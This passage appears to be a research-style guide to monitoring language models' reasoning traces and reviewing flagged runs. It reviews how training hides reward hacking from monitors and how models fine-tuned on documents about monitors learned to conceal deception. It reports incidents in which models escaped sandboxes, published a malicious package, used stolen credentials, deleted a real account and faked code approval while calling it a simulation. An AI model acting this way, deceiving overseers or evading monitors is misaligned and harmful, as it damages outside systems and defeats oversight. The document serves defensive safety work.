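OpenAI could also check the imagined case directly. If a model mentions such goals in 0.1% of its traces, a search of 3,000 random traces has a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. The traces would have to come from before the affected training or early in it, since a model that had already learned not to mention the goals would leave nothing to find. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may well have already run such a search.

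Readers outside OpenAI have to decide how far to trust the company on points like this. To its credit, OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to its post. But the reviewer judged the post "absolutely not convincing" to anyone who assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people.

### How much these accidents matter

If the imagined case had really happened, a trace monitor might still work well against harmful actions. The reviewer expects that the model's trace would probably still show when the model was trying to do damage. But the company would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and it might then deploy the model more widely or use its outputs to train other models.

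Redwood Research's reviewer considers it very plausible that two other pressures on traces matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. One is training new models on the outputs of older ones. The other is spillover, in which training on answers also changes how a model writes its traces. The reviewer warns activists and company staff against concentrating too much on preventing training on traces. In Redwood Research's earlier piece, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, but he doesn't think accidental grading is the main reason.

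Redwood's stronger objection is that the accidents cast doubt on the companies' ability to carry out their own plans. Redwood notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on traces when arguing that its models were safe, and it doesn't consider the accidents typical of Anthropic's safety work. It worries more about what happens when AI systems do most of the development and people have less time to check it, because a company that can't tell whether its graders are reading traces may also fail to notice when it trains on its own safety tests. For that reason, an audit that takes a couple of person-weeks is worth doing even if the accidents turn out to have changed very little.

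## Finding pressure that reaches the trace through other rewards and data

Even if a developer stops every grader from reading traces and repairs any accidental grading, the traces can still reveal very little. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so rewarding answers or response length, or training on old transcripts, can also change what the model writes in its trace.

### Output rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

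Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models that differed only in their output reward. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts, which stated the task plainly, but one earned reward for doing the task and the other for doing something else.

| Task | True reward | Faulty reward | Hacks with true reward | Hacks with faulty reward |
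|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Compare a Gemini and a Claude response that people liked equally | Equal scores | 0.9 for Gemini, 0.1 for Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Solve a LeetCode programming problem | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 11–15% | 59–67% |

The ranges cover three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, each trained with three random seeds. On average, the models with the faulty reward hacked 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read the prompt and trace but not the answer flagged only 18% of the hacking runs.

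The traces mostly kept discussing the stated task. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. The training formula given earlier suggests how this can happen. Suppose the trace plans a 900-word answer and the model writes 2,500 words. The faulty reward is 1, so training reinforces the plan and also makes an overlong answer more likely after a similar plan. The model can learn the whole hack when it writes the answer, and the reward puts no pressure on the trace to match.

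Traces on the programming task varied a lot between training runs. In some, the gpt-oss models drafted their solution in the trace, and the monitor could detect that it was wrong. In others, the trace shrank to phrases like "Output code". On the comparison task, traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and the monitor caught almost nothing. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini, an older monitor, with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna helped on the other two tasks but not on this one. That isn't surprising, because a score of 0.9 for one response looks like an ordinary opinion. The bias shows up only across many comparisons, or when someone swaps the two labels and the score moves with the label.

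Monitorability was low even without a contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt repeated the word-limit task without mentioning the limit, the average monitorability score barely changed, going from 0.21 to 0.19 out of 1. It fell for two models and rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed many topics to cover, which showed that a long answer was coming.

The faults in these rewards are more extreme than most real ones. A fully correct program earned nothing on the programming task, whereas the two-test median grader would at least have rewarded it. The 87% is therefore weak evidence of how often hacking arises in practice. Although the paper's title refers to degradation, monitorability was mostly low throughout training. The models seldom hacked before training, so there was no earlier period when they hacked and wrote about it. The experiment is stronger evidence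 that models can learn a hack without ever writing about it than that they stop writing about hacks they used to mention.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports something similar from its mathematics and Lean environments. With only an output reward, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply as the models learned to hack, and the paper calls this obfuscation without any pressure on the trace. Some of that drop occurs because hacks become more common, which makes a monitor that rarely flags anything less accurate even if the traces haven't changed. The estimated information between trace and output also fell, but this can happen because outputs become more alike and leave less to predict.

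The monitor's low recall in both environments, reported earlier, is harder to explain away. But it caught nearly every hack in the Python environment. A faulty reward can therefore produce hacking that is either open or silent in the trace, and a developer has to check which.

One way to check is to replay the traces. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the hacking models to the original model, which had never learned the hack, and let it write the answers. On the word-limit task, it exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases, though they had set the limit so that nine in ten of its ordinary responses would fit. Those traces did contain evidence of the hack, probably in the long lists of topics, and the monitor failed to use it. On the programming task, the figure was only 26% to 36%. A developer can run the same check with an old checkpoint and the hidden tests. If the replayed answers fail far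 more often than the old checkpoint's own answers, a better monitor may help. If they don't, the evidence probably isn't in the trace, and the developer is more likely to catch the hack with a method like TRACE, described earlier, which measures how much of its reasoning a model needed to earn the reward.

### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the hack in advance. Because the models discussed whatever was in their prompts, a prompt that describes the real reward should produce traces that discuss it.

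The method needs two training runs. During the first, the developer regularly samples answers to 50 held-out prompts and stores them with their rewards. A language model is given the five prompts whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer tries each description in the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises the model's reward most. The second run starts again from the original model, with the description added to the prompt for half of the attempts. The updates train the model to produce the traces and answers from those attempts when given the ordinary prompt, so that it learns to state the objective without being told it.

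The monitor then flagged 85% of hacking runs, up from 18%. Two scores based on the metric from Guan and colleagues described earlier also rose, from 0.13 to 0.37 for detecting whether a particular run is a hack and from 0.17 to 0.59 for detecting which reward the model had trained on. Traces on the programming task now contained lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

False alarms also increased. Some were arguably not mistakes, because the monitor flagged programs meant to fail one test that were counted as harmless when they failed all ten. Others were clear mistakes. On the comparison task, the description of the *correct* reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged properly trained models for stating that aim. The method also failed to raise monitorability for gpt-oss-120b on the word-limit task, where the hacking rate fell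 from 100% to 45% instead. That case accounts for most of the drop in the average hacking rate, from 87% to 79%.

This remedy is strange in one respect, because it trains a model to hack openly when the developer already has a good description of the fault. In one of the descriptions for the programming task, the reward was effectively inverted and favoured solutions that would fail a valid test. Anyone who read that should repair the grader. Generating the descriptions may therefore be the more useful half of the method, as an easy check on any environment where a model is earning high rewards. Training the model to hack openly makes more sense where nobody can repair the reward, for instance because it comes from a model of human preferences.

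The descriptions need checking before anyone acts on them. For two of the properly trained programming models, the language model wrongly suggested that the grader scored familiar-looking code above correct code. Submitting a few correct but unusual programs to the grader would have shown that this was wrong.

### Training answers to look good

A correct output reward can also change the trace if it depends on how the answer looks. Developers routinely train models to give answers that people will like. According to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of published training methods, the most common recipe does this training after the model has learned to reason, and developers often don't say whether the reward model is given the trace. Even if it isn't, training on the answer can still change the trace.

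One path runs through the answer. The weight that training gives to a trace is the average reward of the answers that follow it:

Q(x, z) = Σ π(y | x, z) · R(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Two traces that lead to the same answer get the same weight, as explained earlier, but different traces tend to lead to different answers. Suppose the model has to submit its median function with a short explanation for the user, and a grader subtracts 1 if the explanation admits to a shortcut. If the trace contains the line about skipping the even case, the explanation repeats it 40% of the time. Without the line, the explanation admits the shortcut 5% of the time. The trace with the line then earns 0.35 less on average, although no grader has read it.

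Pressure can also reach the trace through the model's weights. Training the model not to mention shortcuts in its explanations changes the same parameters it uses to write traces, so the habit can carry over. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Greenblatt makes an informed guess that this matters a good deal for Anthropic's models, because they don't sharply distinguish the trace from the answer and sometimes think in the answer.

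Drori and colleagues (2025) argue that monitorability can decline simply because one model writes both the trace and the graded output. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that this decline can spread to unfamiliar tasks. They rewarded small Qwen3 models for using leaked information in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's mistaken belief or a grader's incorrect scores. They penalised the models if the summary after the trace revealed it, but did not penalise the trace itself. On a type of task left out of training, the models still used the leaked information, and their traces revealed it less often.

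The same thing happened with medical questions, which the training had not covered. In one example, the model feigned uncertainty in its trace about basic first aid for burns, then endorsed the user's preference for essential oils. The experiment paired the penalty with a reward for the bad behaviour and used tasks that a model can hack without written reasoning, both of which make hiding more likely. The published graphs also show the clearest of four runs, so the result shows that spillover can generalise but not how often it does.

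The test for accidental grading changes the trace and recomputes the reward but keeps the answer fixed, so it can't detect spillover. To detect spillover, the developer has to let the model write a new answer after each edited trace. In the median example, the developer would take traces that contain the line about the even case, delete that line from copies, sample answers from both versions and compare the average reward. With a gap as large as 0.35, a few dozen answers per version would be enough.

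A developer can detect the path through the weights with a short training experiment, by updating the model using only the second term of the training formula, for the answer, and checking whether its traces change. If they do, the shared weights are responsible. A more drastic response is to have one model write the trace and another write the answer, and to train only the second for appearance. The survey of open-weight training lists how well this "mind/face" approach works as an open question.

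### Penalties on length

Long traces cost more to generate, so developers have a reason to reward short ones. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 with a length penalty so harsh that its reasoning ran to a paragraph at most. Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

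*Side effects of length penalty in RL* gives a typical formula:

R = accuracy × (1 − α · s(d))

Here d is how many standard deviations longer the response is than the average correct attempt, and s is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the average. With α = 0.4, a correct response gets a reward of about 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and about 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer.

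Before training, a developer can also use the formula to estimate how much reward the model would lose in each environment by including an admission. Near the average length, n extra tokens reduce the reward by roughly α · n / (4 × the standard deviation). If the line about the even case is 15 tokens long and response lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, including it reduces the reward by 0.0015. If the standard deviation is 50 tokens, the reduction is 0.03, twenty times as much. Any single sentence is therefore most at risk where responses are short and similar in length. On long tasks, the penalty mostly affects larger habits, such as whether the model works through a problem in writing at all.

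Anwar and colleagues measured the effect on gpt-oss-120b. They penalised the length of its correct responses to difficult science questions for 200 training steps. Another language model gave the traces a single score from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility.

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
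| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The average trace shrank by two thirds, from 71 sentences to 24, while the score on the science questions fell by only about 8%. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the final answer fell from 41.9% to 37.4%, but the margins of error are wide and overlap.

The Python experiments described earlier showed that coverage can rise while the monitor catches far fewer hacks. A small drop in the score could hide a serious loss for monitoring if the missing sentences are the ones that mention hacks, or it could be irrelevant to monitoring.

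*Side effects of length penalty in RL* even found an improvement. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with the formula above, then gave them multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Among responses that switched to the hinted answer, the share whose trace gave the hint as a reason rose steadily as the penalty shortened the models' reasoning. With the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after accounting for the shift towards shorter responses.

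An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reported the opposite, and most of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define faithfulness. The earlier paper counted a trace as faithful if words like "Stanford" or "professor" appeared. The newer study required the trace to present the answer as depending on the hint, so a trace with a mention of the professor followed by a promise to reason independently counted as unfaithful. The placement of the hint in the prompt also changed the results. Neither definition is clearly right for an operator, because a mention of the hint alone can be enough for a monitor to flag the trace.

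The length penalty also made Qwen3-4B more likely to take shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original model went through it word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once. The shortcut was visible in the trace, as an operator would hope, though this was a single task with 100 attempts per model.

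On this evidence, moderate length penalties don't seem to severely harm monitoring, but none of these experiments compared how many hacks a monitor catches before and after compression. An operator with a collection of known hacks can make that comparison, and should do so whenever the penalty changes.

### Traces inherited from older models

Most developers of open-weight reasoning models begin by fine-tuning on a large set of written traces, often from an earlier model. According to the survey of their methods, DeepSeek kept readable traces from a previous model when it trained DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen3 team removed traces that showed guesswork or reasoning inconsistent with the answer.

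When the check on the answer is faulty, those filters can act like the reject filter described earlier, keeping runs that hack the check without saying so and discarding runs whose traces discuss whether to guess. The people who built the filters wanted readable traces and may never have thought of the filters as monitors. The survey presents the effect on monitorability as an open question.

Indirect evidence suggests that a new model learns more from traces than how to solve problems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that after a small Llama model learned from a Qwen model's traces, the two agreed more closely on which sentences in a trace deserved attention. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models trained on a reasoning model's output leaked less private information than standard instruction-tuned models, but gave stereotyped responses to more ordinary prompts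 (10.5% versus 4.9%). Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that traces can pass on goals even when the data is filtered to prevent it.

None of this shows that a habit of leaving hacks out of the trace passes from one model to the next. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research says only that future models *could* partly inherit obfuscated thinking if they start from affected traces. It also suggests that the starting data may contain examples in which a model clearly reasoned without writing the reasoning down, which would teach the same habit even without a monitor.

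The hypothesis is easy to test. The developer can fine-tune one copy of a base model on the suspect traces and another on traces from a model with no known pressure, then give both copies tasks with known faults. If 40% of one copy's hacks come with an admission and 20% of the other's do, about 80 hacks from each are enough to detect the difference. It also helps to run outcome checks on the old data, because training on a hack that its trace doesn't mention directly teaches the model to hack silently.

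Data that teaches a model to control the form of its traces needs the same scrutiny. Current models are bad at following instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, which makes it harder for them to evade monitors on purpose. Early results in METR's *Fine-tuning CoT controllability* (2026) suggest this weakness may be easy to remove. Fine-tuning open models on traces that followed one set of such instructions also made them better at following instructions from a different test. METR has not shown that these models became harder to monitor, but the ability matters if a model also has a reason to use it.

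### Documents that describe the monitor

A model can acquire such a reason from the documents it is trained on. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents. These first taught the models to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads traces and triggers a shutdown if it finds signs of concealment. The documents contained no examples of evasive reasoning, and the training used no reward.

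Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with gpt-oss-120b and tested it on 200 new customer-service scenarios. When the product had a defect, the model explicitly denied it in 55.6% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the original model. The monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

The two figures have different causes. The documents about concealment taught the model to deny defects, so the denial rate is weak evidence about the monitor's effect. The description of the monitor could explain the low recall, and Haskins and colleagues had a control for this. In their version, a model that read more documents about concealment but none about a monitor gave itself away in about 96% of its deceptive runs, compared with about 32% for the model that had read about the monitor.

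One commenter on the work suggested a more innocent explanation: the model is extending its rule against disclosing internal information to a trace that it now treats as visible to outsiders. That may be right, and it would matter for judging the model's intentions, but the monitor misses the same denials either way. Across the eight models tested, those with more control over their traces also hid more from the monitor (a correlation of 0.80), which is why METR's result deserves attention. Detection fell by much less when the deception needed more written reasoning, such as constructing a command to steal credentials.

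Haskins and colleagues caution that their models had far more concentrated exposure to such documents than ordinary training would provide. They suggest keeping descriptions of monitoring out of training data. A developer can't remove everything on the public web about monitoring, but it can search its own data for its monitor's prompts, internal documentation and past flags. These texts are the most useful for evading that particular monitor, and the easiest to find. The developer can also ask a new model, in many different ways, who reads its reasoning and what they look for. If an answer is accurate and detailed, the developer has reason to search the data again.

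### When training on answers helps

Output rewards don't always make traces less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding only accuracy and format. They measured monitorability mainly by adding hints to test questions and checking whether a monitor could tell from the trace when a hint had influenced the answer. The scores again use Guan and colleagues' metric.

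| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it depended heavily on the training data. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint in the period, so chance fluctuations can only raise them. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score on code questions and on tests of whether it was hiding its abilities. Instruction-following tasks, which ask for answers that satisfy explicit constraints, helped most, even when added late. Qwen3-4B reached a peak of 0.64 when 600 steps on these tasks followed 600 steps on the other data, compared with 0.54 for training without them.

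Better performance didn't reliably come with better monitorability, and some correlations between the two were negative. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more uniform responses and to models paying more attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the trace.

That explanation largely reconciles their results with those of Yan and Hewitt. In a hint test, the cause of the bad answer is in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to its prompt is more likely to mention it. Yan and Hewitt's hacks came from the reward, and the prompt contained no sign of them. A model that attended more closely to the prompt would discuss the stated task more carefully while doing something else. The same training could therefore raise a model's score on hint tests without making it more likely to mention its learned hacks, so an operator who relies on hint tests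 alone may wrongly conclude that the model would disclose those hacks too.

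## Sending flags to human review

Human review came last in the ranking of uses because it doesn't change the model's weights, provided nobody trains on the reviewers' decisions. It is also slow, and reviewers make mistakes. A developer relying on it must set up several things before the first flag arrives, starting with the log.

### Log traces where training code can't read them

A reviewer needs the whole run: the prompt, the trace, each action with its result, and the versions of the model and the monitor. These records belong in storage that training code has no permission to read, so that a mistake in an environment's code can't pull old traces or verdicts into a reward.

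People can't review a run that wasn't recorded. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

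A log can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is, so none of that traffic reached a reviewer. A trace monitor could fail in the same way, though these filters were not trace monitors. An easy precaution is to send a known bad run through the whole system every day and raise an alarm if it doesn't reach the reviewers' queue.

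### Set the threshold by the hours available

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 runs, 200 of them bad, and each flag takes a reviewer ten minutes. The table applies these numbers to the three versions of the coding model that Anwar and colleagues measured, one that had learned to evade the monitor and two that they had repaired.

| Version | Flags | Bad runs among them | Hours to read all flags | Hours per bad run found | Bad runs missed |
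|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading | 287 | 3 | 48 | 16 | 197 |
| Repaired with the constraint | 457 | 75 | 76 | 1.0 | 125 |
| Repaired without the constraint | 2,079 | 109 | 346 | 3.2 | 91 |

A reviewer picking runs at random would need about 8.3 hours to find each bad run, and reviewing the evading model's flags is no faster. After the constrained repair, a reviewer finds a bad run about once an hour. Each extra bad run found after the unconstrained repair takes about eight hours of review.

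The longer queue can even lead reviewers to find fewer bad runs. Say the 10,000 runs arrive every week, and four reviewers with 32 hours each per week can read 768 of them. If they reserve 300 of those for runs that nobody flagged, they can read 468 flagged runs, which covers the whole queue after the constrained repair. After the unconstrained repair, they would read less than a quarter of the queue and find about 25 bad runs, a third as many as after the constrained repair.

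If the monitor gives each run a score instead of a yes or no, the developer can set the threshold so that the flags just fill the hours reviewers have available. The right threshold then depends on staffing as much as on the monitor, and it should change when either does.

Ten minutes is plausibly enough to review a short programming task but far too little for a long agent run. In one case that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than five hours.

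### Sort the queue by possible harm

A flag's urgency depends on how likely it is to be correct, how much harm the action could do, and whether anyone can undo it. Reviewers can leave a median function that games its tests until Monday, but they should immediately check an agent that is using someone else's password. After the constrained repair, a flag has about a 16% chance of being correct. Reviewers should still put a flag with a 2% chance ahead of it if the action would do more than eight times as much harm. They can best judge severity from the agent's permissions and actions, because its reasoning can sound calm even when the action is dangerous.

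At a large developer, there are too many flags for people to sort by hand. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a monitor that raised about 10,000 flags a week on employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 42 people working full time. Anthropic used a second model to remove common false alarms and a summarising tool to condense what remained. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, the number of runs sent for manual review had risen to about 50 a week, according to ai.rud.is.

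Some automation is unavoidable at that volume, but each stage can discard a bad run, so the recall of the whole system is the product of the recall at each stage. Anthropic's first monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic runs with subtle attacks, but the company had not run that test on the filter behind it. If the filter discarded 30% of the attacks it received, only 64% of the original attacks would reach the summaries. Testing the whole chain with known bad runs would measure its overall recall, and a person should regularly read a random sample of the runs the filter discards.

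A monitor, however accurate, also can't flag actions it never reads. ai.rud.is reports that in August, one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the consequential actions taken through common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools.

### Read the actions before the trace

A trace can mislead a careful reader, as Anthropic discovered when it investigated its own models. In July 2026, it disclosed that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

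The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To open an account, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. They probably belonged to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

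The model kept calling all this a simulation in its trace. PyPI's bot defences briefly made it suspect that it was on the real internet. One action later, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that reading in a longer assessment in September and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

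The September assessment compared the trace with the evidence the model had seen. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the result of each action on its own, judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original trace, the model clearly treated only 1% as real. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the prompt saying there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation.

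In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of traces in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) about 45% of the time, much as before.

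The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible real-world harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when told the answer was a private note that operators wouldn't see. For 19% of the actions where the model called the environment simulated in its trace, tools that translate its activations into words found signs of "this is real". These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so a reviewer shouldn't assume it was lying.

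The trace was still valuable because it showed more than the actions alone, which would have shown only that the model attacked real systems. It also showed that the model knew such an attack would be wrong and where it reasoned its way past that objection, so the researchers knew which moments to re-run. They could use the trace as evidence of how the model justified its actions without accepting the justification.

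Automated monitors can make the same mistake that Anthropic's staff made in July. In a test, Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads runs after they finish, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the trace and about 50% when it couldn't. The trace's repeated mentions of a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted.

Traces should still be part of monitoring, though. In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system. The monitor flagged that run because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its trace. When given only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing.

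An operator can run the monitor both with and without the trace, and send a run to a person if either version flags it. The combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two, so the review queue might double. Anthropic's earlier tests had not shown a need for this. In February, Anthropic reported that its monitor caught all 37 simple attack runs supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, whether or not the monitor could see the model's own turns. Those attacks were presumably obvious from the rest of the transcript, so they couldn't show how a persuasive trace would affect the monitor.

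Human reviewers can protect themselves by reading in a fixed order. They should go through the actions and results and write down what happened and whom it affected before they open the trace to learn what the model noticed and how it explained its choices. If the explanation would excuse the behaviour, they need support for it from outside the trace. In the Mythos 5 case, checking whether PyPI listed the package would have settled whether the attack was real.

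### Record a verdict and a cause

The reviewer should judge what the model did and note separately whether the trace revealed it. The reviewer should also record the cause separately, because similar behaviour can need different fixes. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved the same configuration error, but Anthropic found that other things had also gone wrong.

| Model | What else went wrong | What changed its behaviour in later tests |
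|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It explained away signs that the internet was real | An explicit statement that the host was real stopped the upload by the original route |
| Internal research model | The exercise shut down its target after 24 hours | With a permitted way to give up, it always did so within four turns of losing the target |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | A notice forbidding access cut its activity against the company from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero |
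| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference for Opus 4.7, which had already identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. A reviewer who grouped this case with Mythos 5's under "thought it was a simulation" would have recommended the wrong fix. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a broken command kept it going. A reviewer who recorded only the attack would miss the broken command.

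Reviewers also sometimes dismiss correct flags. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this kept faulty training environments in use too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

A second reader can measure how often this happens. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 15 of the 75 correct flags after the constrained repair. Those 15 would be among the 397 dismissed flags, and a second reader who checked a random 100 of the 397 would find about four of them. Checking 100 flags takes about 17 hours. The second reader shouldn't know the first reader's reasons.

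Monotony probably causes some of these mistakes. Anthropic found that employees' review of Claude Code's commands seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suspects that people become less careful because almost every command is harmless. In the queue after the constrained repair, five out of six flags are false. Adding some known bad runs to the queue would show how many the reviewers catch, and might keep them alert.

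### Decide the response, and block what can't wait

Some harm happens too quickly for a human review queue to prevent it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but 15 machines had already installed it. Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account. A weekly review would have found both cases only after the harm was done, so software has to block irreversible actions before a person reviews them.

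Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also asks outside organisations to continuously monitor the thinking, actions and network activity of any unreleased model they test with reduced safeguards. If the model exceeds the scope of the exercise, the monitor should alert a person and the tester should end the run.

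Ending the run is safer than issuing a warning, which may not stop the model. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Blocking can miss harmful actions or stop legitimate ones. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, by contrast, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of these three transcripts, including many before the model had reached the internet. Blocking everything they flag would make legitimate security testing almost impossible. A narrower rule could require approval for publishing software, deleting records,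 spending money or using credentials outside the task, and leave everything else to the review queue.

An incident report should list each action separately. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the findings, the model acted against real targets in ten runs, and the institute identified 19 distinct actions. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it. A single flag for the whole run would have hidden most of that detail. Listing actions also avoids Anthropic's July mistake, because readers can judge the actions without first deciding what the model believed.

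After the immediate danger has passed, someone has to decide how thoroughly to investigate each case. Anthropic said in February that it was more likely to staff large efforts for major problems, such as reward hacking, than for rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but the company also said that its investigations, which it expected to catch blatant misalignment, might not reliably catch subtler kinds. A rare, ambiguous flag can be the first sign of subtle misalignment, so it is worth keeping unresolved cases and searching for similar ones whenever a new model arrives.

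### Sample the runs nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged runs cannot learn how many bad runs the monitor missed. After the constrained repair, 9,543 of the 10,000 runs have no flag, and 125 of those are bad. A random sample of 300 unflagged runs should contain about four bad ones. Reading the sample takes 50 hours, two thirds as long as reading all the flagged runs.

If reviewers find four bad runs in the sample of 300, they can estimate that about 127 bad runs went unflagged. Together with the 75 they caught, this suggests a recall of 37%, close to the true figure. The estimate is rough, because four in 300 is compatible with about 35 to 320 missed runs, or a recall between 19% and 68%. Even if the sample contained no bad runs, the monitor could still have missed up to about 95. Pooling several weeks of samples narrows the range, as long as the model and monitor stay the same.

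The sample is most useful for the evading model. Its 287 flagged runs include three bad ones, while a sample of 300 unflagged runs would include about six. If reviewers find at least as many bad runs among the unflagged as among the flagged, they have good reason to stop trusting the monitor, even if it flags few runs.

The sample works only if reviewers can recognise a bad run without help from the trace. A silent hack may leave no sign in the trace, so a reviewer who relies on the trace may pass the run just as the monitor did. For coding tasks, hidden tests can check all 9,543 unflagged runs automatically, so people need to examine only the failures. Where no such tests exist, reviewers have to inspect the actions and their results.

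Random sampling can't reliably find very rare disasters. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only after coming across those transcripts in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Reading those at ten minutes each would have taken one person more than 750 working years. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

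Those incidents consisted of seven runs. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a four-in-a-million chance of including one, so a targeted search was the only realistic option. But rediscovering four known incidents is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search would miss, since a method that catches only half of all incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Planting realistic examples in the logs, without telling the people who run the search, would be a better test.

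### Keep verdicts out of the reward

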